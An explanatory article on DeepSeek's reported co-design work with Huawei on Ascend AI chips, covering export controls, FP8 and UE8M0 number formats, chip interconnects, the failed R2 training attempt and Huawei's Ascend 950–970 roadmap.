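# DeepSeek's part in designing Huawei's Ascend AI chips

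## The two companies and what an AI chip has to do

On 19 October 2026 The Information reported in *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, was working closely with the Chinese electronics group Huawei on the design of Huawei's future AI chips. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Huawei engineers had been working in DeepSeek's offices, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* (2026). Large customers often tell a chipmaker what they would like, but this collaboration was reportedly closer, as Hess (2026) noted in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*. Such work is usually called co-design, in which engineers develop a chip and the models that run on it together and change each to suit the other. The report drew attention because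 US rules bar Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, from selling its best chips in China. A Chinese chip designed around the needs of a strong Chinese developer might let China produce leading models without Nvidia.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who studied engineering at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund and by 2021 was buying Nvidia chips for AI research, reportedly about 10,000 A100s. In July 2023 High-Flyer spun off the research group as DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, with Liang as chief executive. Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek until January 2025, when it released R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. Nvidia's share price fell by about a sixth in one day as investors questioned whether good models needed so many chips.

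DeepSeek publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the models on their own machines. It does not release the training data. Open weights are attractive to a chipmaker because every buyer of its chips can run a well-known model on them, provided the necessary software exists.

High-Flyer's money paid for all this until June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round. The round valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion and made it China's most valuable AI startup, Li (2026) reported in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. By November the valuation had reached $86 billion, a Straits Times figure cited by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026). Liang kept control and, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements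 founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

DeepSeek's flagship in late 2026 was V4.1 Flash, released in September. It scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, against 83.4 for the best model from the American company Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported those scores in early October in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), citing the analyst Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence. Lea put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure probably overstates how well Chinese models are doing, since only three of the top fifteen models on the list were Chinese, and Lea warned that such rankings keep changing. The outside evidence that Franzen (2026) cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash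 debuts* pointed to good performance for the price more than to a lead in ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), ranked V4.1 Flash above DeepSeek's own much larger V4 Pro at about a quarter of the cost.

Huawei, which Ren Zhengfei founded in Shenzhen in 1987, is far older and larger than DeepSeek. It became known for telephone networks and later for smartphones. In 2018 it announced its first Ascend chips, a family of AI processors. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying it with American technology without a licence. In 2020 the department extended the ban to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. The extension hurt Huawei more, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading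 maker of advanced chips, had until then produced many of its designs, as World Trade Scanner's *Huawei in AI Partnership with DeepSeek* (2026) recounts. Huawei has since had to rely on less advanced Chinese factories and has tried to make up for weaker chips by linking large numbers of them.

Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that each company can supply what the other lacks. Huawei trains its own models, called Pangu, but in their view it has no frontier laboratory to prove that its chips can handle the most demanding work. DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy the computing power it needs.

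### Arithmetic, memory and links

A language model consists mostly of matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Software splits a text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers. The model then multiplies these lists by one matrix of parameters after another. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of it can be done at the same time. A general-purpose processor has relatively few cores, each able to follow complicated and varied instructions, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, devotes much of its area to thousands of small units that only multiply and add.

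Multiplying two matrices means combining each row of the first with each column of the second. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product AB is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

Two chips can share this job. Chip 1 takes the left column of A and the top row of B, and chip 2 takes the rest. Chip 1 then computes a table with rows (5, 6) and (15, 18), and chip 2 computes one with rows (14, 16) and (28, 32). The chips have to send each other these partial results and add them entry by entry to get the answer, which has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each chip does half of the multiplications, but the two have to exchange data, which a single chip would not need to do.

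Real matrices have thousands of rows. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion arithmetic operations. A chip's raw speed is usually measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. A hypothetical chip that performs 10^15 operations per second (1 PFLOP/s) would finish the arithmetic in 1.1 milliseconds. If its memory delivers 4 terabytes per second and each number takes up 2 bytes, moving the matrices in and out of memory would take about 0.1 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would therefore stay busy, and their speed would limit how fast the chip multiplies the matrices.

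When the chip multiplies the same matrix by the list of numbers for a single token, the arithmetic time drops to about 0.13 microseconds, but fetching the entire matrix still takes 34 microseconds. The arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their number would not speed up the work. The speed of such work depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor.

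The remaining limit is the interconnect, the links between chips. Splitting the large multiplication over two of the imaginary chips, as in the small example, cuts the arithmetic to 0.55 milliseconds. If both chips need the full result, each must send about 134 megabytes. Over a link of 400 gigabytes per second this takes 0.34 milliseconds, for a total of 0.89 milliseconds, so the second chip saves only a fifth of the time. Over a link of 100 gigabytes per second the total is 1.9 milliseconds, and two chips are slower than one. Programmers can hide part of the delay by sending some results while the chips compute others, but they cannot hide all of it if the link is too slow. A maker that relies on many weaker chips therefore has to build very good links. The most ambitious form of this is the supernode, a group of chips linked so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine.

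### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model. Capacity's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly developing in-house AI chip to cut Nvidia, Huawei reliance* (2026) describes it as the stage at which the model "generates responses for users". It has two phases with different needs. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, which resembles multiplying two large matrices and depends mainly on arithmetic speed. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time and must read the parameters again for each new token, so speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Operators reduce the bandwidth needed per token by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user.

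Training computes the parameters. The model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. Software measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and adjusts every parameter slightly. This cycle repeats many thousands of times.

As a rule of thumb, training a model that uses N parameters per token on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 × N operations per token. With 40 billion parameters in use and 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Ten thousand of the imaginary chips, working at 35% of their top speed (a respectable rate in practice), would need about 16 days.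 This is the same order of magnitude as the estimate in EconoTimes that training an advanced model on Huawei's hardware could take more than 10,000 linked processors running for several weeks.

Training also needs more memory than inference, because the system must store each parameter's latest correction and some running averages along with the parameter itself. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, while inference uses 2 or fewer. The chips must also work in step, because each group processes different text and all the groups must combine their corrections after every cycle before any can continue. One slow chip therefore delays thousands of others.

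A broken chip can stop a whole training run. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four hours. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals and restart from the latest, but they lose time at each failure. Chip failures disrupt inference much less, since an operator can take a faulty server out of service while the others carry on. This is consistent with Feng's (2026) report in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have done well at inference but struggled with training.

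Training covers two stages. Pre-training is the long first run over trillions of tokens, and it produces a model that can continue almost any text. Post-training turns that model into a useful assistant. Developers show the model good answers, or let it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Post-training usually needs less computing power, and much of it consists of generating attempts, which is inference. A chip that works for post-training may still fail at pre-training. News reports that a company has "trained" a model on some chip often don't specify which stage was involved.

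### Models with experts, and shorter numbers

DeepSeek reduces the arithmetic its models need by using a mixture-of-experts design. Many layers contain a large set of separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about 18. Franzen describes the same kind of design in V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters.

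Despite this saving, a mixture-of-experts model must keep all its experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them, and they usually take up the memory of many chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the system sends every token's numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collects the results. A developer of these models therefore has particular reason to care about the links between chips, and would have a good deal to tell a chip designer about them.

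Shorter number formats also reduce data movement and computing time. AI developers long used 16 or 32 bits per number, while FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. Halving the length of each number halves the data that memory and links must carry, and it roughly doubles the rate of arithmetic on chips with suitable circuits. The parameters of V4.1 Flash would fill 552 gigabytes at 8 bits and 276 gigabytes at 4 bits. A chip's speed in FLOP/s is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format, because the FP4 figure can be about twice the FP8 figure for the same chip.

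Shorter formats are less exact. A common version of FP4 can express only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so software attaches a scaling factor to each small block of numbers. A finished model still works fairly well with this loss of precision, but training is more sensitive to it because training adds up many tiny changes. In the usual version of FP8, the next value after 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.01 to 1 a hundred times, rounding after each step, gives 1 instead of 2. Developers who train in FP8 therefore keep the sensitive sums in longer formats, and they depend on the chip to handle the mix of formats well.

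### Kernels and CUDA

The chip reaches this speed only with software that fits it. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. A good matrix multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into blocks that fit the small, very fast memory on the processor, and fetches the next block while the arithmetic units work on the current one. A poor kernel leaves even a fast chip idle most of the time. The best block size and order of steps depend on the details of the chip.

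Nvidia's platform for writing kernels, CUDA, dates from 2007. Its compiler turns a program into instructions for Nvidia's processors. Huawei's chips use different instructions and arrange their memory differently, so the compiled program does not run on them. Even a faithful translation would often be slow, because the programmer chose every block size for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's own platform, CANN, has a much shorter history and fewer programmers. Most AI researchers never use either platform directly. They write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made kernels, so their code moves easily to another chip if someone has written good kernels for it.

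Chipmakers often help make a model run well on their chips. Developers normally give Nvidia and AMD early versions of major models so that the software runs well from the first day, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. DeepSeek writes many of its own kernels, and it had to provide separate ones for Ascend. At the end of September 2026, it released libraries for computation and communication on Huawei's chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). Rao's *Deepseek and Huawei partner to develop AI software* (2026) described the project as part of China's wider efforts to rely less on American chipmakers.

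### Why DeepSeek cannot simply buy Nvidia's best

In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with links at less than half the speed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. New rules in October 2023 barred sales of the H800 as well. Its successor, the H20, had fast memory and fast links but about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it suited inference much better than training. In December 2024 the US government also restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers need for their own products.

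DeepSeek has looked for ways around the shortage. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed unnamed sources' claims that the company used smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the United States also bans from sale to China. Liang has since told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In October 2026, DeepSeek was still exploring ways to obtain Nvidia's advanced processors, according to EconoTimes.

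## 2025: a failed training attempt and DeepSeek's published requests to chipmakers

### The R2 attempt

DeepSeek's first reported attempt to train a major model on Huawei's chips failed. On 14 August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, wrote that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips after the success of R1 that January. DeepSeek "encountered persistent technical issues" when it tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May, and one source called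 the trouble with Ascend a main reason for the delay.

Accounts of what went wrong differ slightly. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek met three problems while training R2: unstable performance, slow links between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software platform. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* cites industry sources who attribute the same three weaknesses to Chinese chips in general. These weaknesses therefore plausibly stopped R2, but this is not certain. Any of them could have done so, because the chips in a training run depend closely on one another. None of these accounts gives the number of chips or makes clear whether the failure came in pre-training or post-training.

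The number format may have added to the difficulty. DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in FP8, but Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no circuits for FP8 arithmetic, according to The Decoder. On the 910C, DeepSeek would have had to use longer numbers for much of this work. This is an inference from the chip's design, and the reported sources did not name the number format as a cause.

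An earlier report, published by The Information in June 2025 and relayed by TechNode (2025), instead attributed the delay to Liang's dissatisfaction with the model and a shortage of Nvidia's H20, which the US government had barred from sale to China in April. Both explanations can be true, because a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) dates the official encouragement to the weeks after the April ban. That timing fits poorly with a release planned for May, so the account that officials approached DeepSeek soon after R1's release seems more likely.

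Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and Reuters in *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025). They all relied on the Financial Times, so the repetition adds no evidence. The accounts in Tom's Hardware, SiliconANGLE and The Decoder contain no statement from DeepSeek or Huawei about the failed runs. The only expert named in them, Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, thought Huawei was having "growing pains" and would eventually solve them.

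Despite the failed attempt, DeepSeek had decided by early September to train some of its smaller models on Huawei's Ascend chips while keeping Nvidia's for the largest, according to three people cited by The Information and a summary by Gülen (2025), *DeepSeek shifts smaller AI to Huawei chips*. A smaller model needs fewer chips, so slow links between them and frequent failures do less harm.

### A list of requests

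Three months before the news about R2, DeepSeek had published *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of what it wanted from future chips. The paper was written for a computer architecture conference in Tokyo, and Liang is among its fifteen authors. It expands a shorter list that DeepSeek had addressed to AI hardware makers in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

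Both texts draw on the training of V3 with 2,048 Nvidia H800s. They describe the H800's weaknesses, so they cannot explain why training R2 on Ascend failed. But a Huawei chip would have to do the same work to train DeepSeek's models, and these texts are the best public evidence of what DeepSeek would tell Huawei's designers.

### More exact sums in FP8

Each entry in the product of two large matrices is a sum of thousands of small products, and the chip has to keep the running total in a longer format than FP8. Zhao and colleagues found that the H800's matrix units, called Tensor Cores, keep only 13 binary digits after the leading 1. The usual 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 23.

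Suppose the total has reached 4,096. With 13 digits, the next value the chip can store is 4,096.5, and the chip cuts off whatever does not fit, so adding 0.4 a thousand times leaves the total at 4,096 instead of 4,496. In FP32, the next value after 4,096 is only about 0.0005 higher, so almost nothing is lost. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest error was nearly 2%, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

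DeepSeek's software works around this by moving the partial total out of the matrix units after every 128 products and adding it to an FP32 total in the chip's general-purpose cores. Together with the finer scaling described below, this made FP8 good enough for training. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. The extra step still takes time, so Zhao and colleagues want future matrix units to add in FP32 or to let programmers choose the precision, since inference can often use less exact sums than training.

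### A scaling factor for every small block

FP8 also covers a narrow range. In the version DeepSeek uses, the largest value is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore divides the numbers by a scaling factor before converting them, and multiplies the result by that factor afterwards.

This works badly if one number is far larger than the others. If the largest number in a matrix is 44,800, the factor has to be 100. An entry of 0.05 then becomes 0.0005, which rounds to zero. DeepSeek uses a separate factor for every 128 numbers in a token's list and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an unusually large number affects only its own group. V3 represents each token by a list of 7,168 numbers, which needs 56 factors.

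The H800's matrix units can't apply all these factors, so V3's software has to move partial results to the general-purpose cores, which multiply them by the factors and add them up. This traffic keeps the chip from reaching its full speed. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the matrix units take in the factors and do all of this arithmetic themselves. They point out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips already do so for microscaling formats, which are standard formats in which each small block of numbers shares one factor.

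Converting the numbers also wastes memory traffic. To convert 128 numbers from 16 bits to 8, the H800 reads 256 bytes from memory, writes 128 bytes back and later reads those 128 bytes again for the multiplication, a total of 512 bytes. A chip that converted the numbers as they arrived from memory would move only 256. DeepSeek requested this feature in its first list.

The second list includes LogFMT, a format that DeepSeek's engineers designed for traffic between chips but had to abandon. It stores the logarithms of numbers. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, 8-bit LogFMT gave better training accuracy than either common version of FP8. But the H800 computes logarithms slowly, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that chips include circuits to compress and decompress such formats.

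### A separate engine for communication

Sending tokens to experts on other chips uses some of each chip's processing capacity as well as the links between chips. An H800 has 132 processing units (streaming multiprocessors), each with its own matrix units. During training, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 for communication, which meant forwarding data between networks, copying it between areas of memory, adding up the experts' results and converting number formats. Matrix units are the most valuable part of the chip, and the ones in those 20 processing units were almost unused.

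The share of the chip that a separate communication engine would free is easy to work out:

- 20 of 132 units is 15.2% of the chip's processing units.
- With all 132 units available for computation instead of 112, the chip could compute 17.9% faster.
- Over the whole cluster of 2,048 chips, the units reserved for communication amount to about 310 chips.

Zhao and colleagues measured the cluster processing about 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training V3 on its 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. If the whole run sped up by 17.9%, it would take 46 days.

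The real saving would probably be smaller. In V3's training, communication takes about as long as computation, and DeepSeek runs both at the same time to hide the delay. If computation became 18% faster and the links did not, the chips would have to wait for data. The engine would also take up space on the chip. It would be most useful with faster links, which DeepSeek also wants.

DeepSeek would like this engine to be a small processor dedicated to network traffic, either programmable or at least able to copy, forward and add data on its own. For inference, DeepSeek already avoids using the 20 units by having the network cards move data directly between the memories of different chips.

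### One network instead of two

The H800s in V3's cluster sit in servers of eight. In practice, Nvidia's NVLink carries about 160 gigabytes per second in each direction within a server, while each chip's InfiniBand connection to other servers carries about 40. A token's data therefore takes about four times as long to reach a chip in another server as to reach one in the same server.

DeepSeek changed its model to suit these links. In each mixture-of-experts layer of V3, the router picks eight experts for each token from 256 spread over eight servers. If those eight experts were all on different servers, the token's data would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limits the router to experts on at most four servers. The software sends the data once to each of these servers and then distributes it over the fast links, so it crosses the slow network at most four times.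 The drawbacks are that the router sometimes can't pick an expert that would have suited the token better, and that programmers have to coordinate two networks of different speeds.

Zhao and colleagues recommend joining the two into one network that software can use in the same way wherever the data is going. They cite Huawei's Unified Bus among the new approaches. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei uses it to connect AI chips, general-purpose processors and switches in groups of up to about 8,000 AI chips. It uses a single kind of link, where data centres normally use several.

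Huawei's engineers published that design in March 2025, between DeepSeek's two lists. They had already built the hardware modules for it, which take years to develop, so they had probably started before DeepSeek made its first request. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that the companies were already designing chips together, as both had run into the same problem.

Their needs also differed. Liao and colleagues analysed the traffic from training one of Huawei's own mixture-of-experts models. About 97% of it came from splitting single layers and long texts across neighbouring chips, and only 1.5% came from sending tokens to experts, so Huawei gave most of the bandwidth to the short links. When DeepSeek trained V3, it avoided splitting layers because the H800's links were too slow, and its main burden was traffic to and from experts. Liao and colleagues say their network also handles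 expert traffic well. Still, a chipmaker that measures only its own models could easily give bandwidth to the wrong links, and working with outside developers is a good way to avoid that.

### Shorter delays

Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. Zhao and colleagues use a simple estimate to show why both latency and bandwidth matter when V3 answers users.

Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (the eight that the router picks and one that every token uses), and its list has about 7,000 numbers. Each number takes one byte on the way to an expert and two on the way back. Over a link of 50 gigabytes per second, the transfers for one layer take

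3 × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek alternates between two groups of tokens, so that one computes while the other communicates. This doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds, so V3's 61 layers need 14.8 milliseconds for each new token. A user would get at most 67 tokens per second, even if computation added no further delay. With links of 900 gigabytes per second, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a system of 72 tightly linked chips, the same transfers take 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this figure.

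At such speeds, latency becomes a serious obstacle. Even a nearly empty InfiniBand message takes 3.7 microseconds to travel between servers on different switches. That adds 3% to a 121-microsecond transfer, but 55% to a 6.7-microsecond one.

DeepSeek proposes changes to the small steps around each data transfer. It wants AI chips to instruct the network card directly, without going through the server's general-purpose processor, and it wants the card to sit in the same package as the AI chip. It also wants the hardware to guarantee that messages take effect in the right order, because the sender now often has to wait for a confirmation before it can signal that the data is complete. For Ethernet, which is cheaper than InfiniBand but slower to deliver data, Zhao and colleagues want specialized switches and routing that spreads traffic over many paths.

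Memory also limits how fast a model can answer. For each new token, the model rereads data it has stored about all the earlier ones. V3 compresses this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. Zhao and colleagues think compression alone will not be enough, and propose stacking memory on top of the processor to raise memory bandwidth.

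### Finding faults that go unnoticed

DeepSeek's requests about reliability are the closest to the trouble it reportedly had with Ascend. A brief link failure can stop a job, as a broken chip can. Huawei's engineers also planned for such failures by including one spare chip for every 64 in the network that Liao and colleagues describe.

Zhao and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody notices. AI chips have circuits that detect and correct many memory errors, but these circuits miss some errors that change several bits at once, and they do not catch arithmetic mistakes. The run then continues with a wrong number, which can spread through later calculations and damage the model. DeepSeek recommends that chips check their own results, for example with checksums, and that chipmakers give customers tools to test their machines for such faults.

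A checksum for matrix multiplication can be simple. In the earlier example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so the product's columns add up to 62 and 72. Multiplying the column sums of A, (4, 6), by B gives the same two numbers without computing the full product. If a faulty chip had computed 51 instead of 50, the second column would add up to 73 instead of 72, revealing the error. For matrices with thousands of rows, the check adds far less than 1% to the arithmetic, though it has to allow for small differences from rounding.

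### UE8M0, a format for chips not yet on sale

On 21 August 2025, a week after the news about R2, DeepSeek released V3.1, which it had trained with scaling factors in a format called UE8M0. In a comment under its announcement on WeChat, the company added that the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

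UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factors only. The numbers they scale remain in FP8, so The Decoder was wrong to describe UE8M0 as a replacement for DeepSeek's earlier version of FP8. The name means that a factor has no sign (U), eight bits for the exponent (E8) and none for the mantissa (M0), so it can only be a power of two. The code 127 stands for 1, 128 for 2 and 129 for 4.

If the largest number in a block is 1,000, the software would ideally divide the block by about 2.23 to fit FP8's maximum of 448. UE8M0 can't represent 2.23, so the software uses the next higher value it can, 4. Dividing 1,000 by 4 gives 250, which FP8 rounds to 256, and multiplying back by 4 gives 1,024. The 2.4% error is normal for this version of FP8, where rounding can change a number by up to about 6% whatever the factor. Dividing by 4 instead of 2.23 leaves some of the top of FP8's range unused, so a few more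 very small numbers round to zero.

UE8M0 factors are powers of two, which makes them easier for hardware to apply. A chip stores a number like 1,000 as a few digits and a power of two. To multiply it by 4, the chip only adds 2 to the exponent, which takes a tiny circuit and causes no rounding, whereas multiplying by 2.23 requires a full multiplier. UE8M0 factors also take up one byte each, compared with four for FP32 factors. In the microscaling standard, where 32 numbers share a factor, one-byte factors add 3% to the data of an FP8 block, while four-byte factors would add 12.5%.

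DeepSeek had asked chipmakers to build scaling into their matrix units, and UE8M0 made this easier by restricting the scaling factors to powers of two. The H800 gains little from the format because its matrix units cannot apply scaling factors. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek had already used power-of-two factors for some of the data in V3. It now extended them to the parameters and to the numbers that pass between layers. Training with these factors from the start of this stage lets the parameters adapt to them, whereas converting a finished model would add new rounding errors.

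The change was an early sign that models and Chinese chips were being fitted to each other, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek was helping to design any chip. The microscaling standard dates from 2023, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it, as LongPort's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* explains. DeepSeek's technical description of V3.1 gave compatibility with microscaling formats as the reason for using UE8M0 and did not mention Chinese chips. DeepSeek could have chosen the format from public documents, although its remark on WeChat suggests that it knew something about the chipmakers' plans.

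DeepSeek did not say which chipmaker it meant or whether the chips would be for training or inference, and it did not answer Jiang's questions for *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency*. Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei in AI chips, still rose 20% in a day. Huawei was also a plausible candidate, and in September it announced the Ascend 950, which can compute in FP8.

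### V3.2 on Ascend from the first day

On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model that ran on Ascend chips from launch. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* described this as a shift in priorities away from reliance on Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek's instructions for the model listed ready-made software packages for two kinds of Ascend server alongside those for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI350. DeepSeek also published kernels in TileLang, an open-source language for programming chips from different makers.

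According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its widely used open-source program, an 8-bit version needs either one newer Ascend server with 16 processors or two older ones with eight each. Both options provide 1,024 gigabytes of memory. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, which is too much for a single older server.

All this support was for inference, which DeepSeek had reportedly left to Ascend after the R2 attempt. V3.2-Exp still needed new kernels, because it used a new method of selecting which earlier tokens to consult. Someone must have written and tested the Ascend versions before the model's public release, so Huawei's engineers, or others who programmed for its chips, probably received the model early.

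## The Ascend 950 and its successors

On 18 September 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek's remark about upcoming domestic chips, Huawei announced the Ascend 950, which could compute in FP8. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the chip and two later generations at the company's annual conference in Shanghai, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. He also said that Chinese factories would lag in manufacturing technology for a relatively long time, so Huawei would concentrate on linking large numbers of chips.

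### The roadmap and its revision

Huawei changed the plan at the same conference a year later. Its deputy chairman Wang Tao said that the Ascend 960 was ahead of schedule and, like the 950, would come in two versions. The 960DT would be ready three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early, according to 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*.

The table combines the 2025 specifications listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* with newer figures from 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (2026). A dash marks a figure that neither source gives. The interconnect figures probably count both directions, so 2 TB/s would mean about 1 TB/s each way.

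| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Revised date or status | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | FP4 (PFLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | in production since Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | expected on Huawei Cloud in August 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960 (single version) | Q4 2027 | split into 960DT and 960PR | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
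| 960DT | – | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | – |
| 960PR | – | Q3 2027 | – | 8 | – | – | – |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

The August date for the 950DT comes from TrendForce, a market research firm. The 960PR's FP4 speed is twice what Huawei had planned for the 960, as Shilov (2026) noted in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Wang also announced an Ascend 980 for 2029.

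Wang's dates are for the chips, and the large machines that use them will follow later. 李 expects the air-cooled 960 supernode in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the third. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, puts each a quarter later. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand.

The 960's greater speed will have to come mostly from more silicon. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to produce the 950 and the 960 with the same manufacturing process. Huawei would then need larger dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) or more of them in each package. The 970 will probably use a newer process that fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei also plans to stack computing layers, but it will not do this in an Ascend chip before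 2030.

### One die design, two kinds of memory

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same die design but different memory. Huawei designed both types of memory. Xu recommended the 950PR for prefill (reading the prompt) and for systems that suggest products or videos. Its memory, HiBL 1.0, is meant to be cheap. The 950DT is for training and decode (writing the answer), and its memory, HiZQ 2.0, is meant to be fast.

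Dividing arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth shows what difference this makes. At FP8, the two versions can perform

- 950PR: 10^15 ÷ (1.6 × 10^12) = 625 operations per byte read from memory
- 950DT: 10^15 ÷ (4 × 10^12) = 250 operations per byte.

If a task needs fewer operations per byte than this, the arithmetic units have to wait for data. An FP8 parameter takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, so a chip that processes n tokens together performs 2n operations for every byte of parameters it reads. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the 950PR has to process at least 313 tokens together, and the 950DT at least 125.

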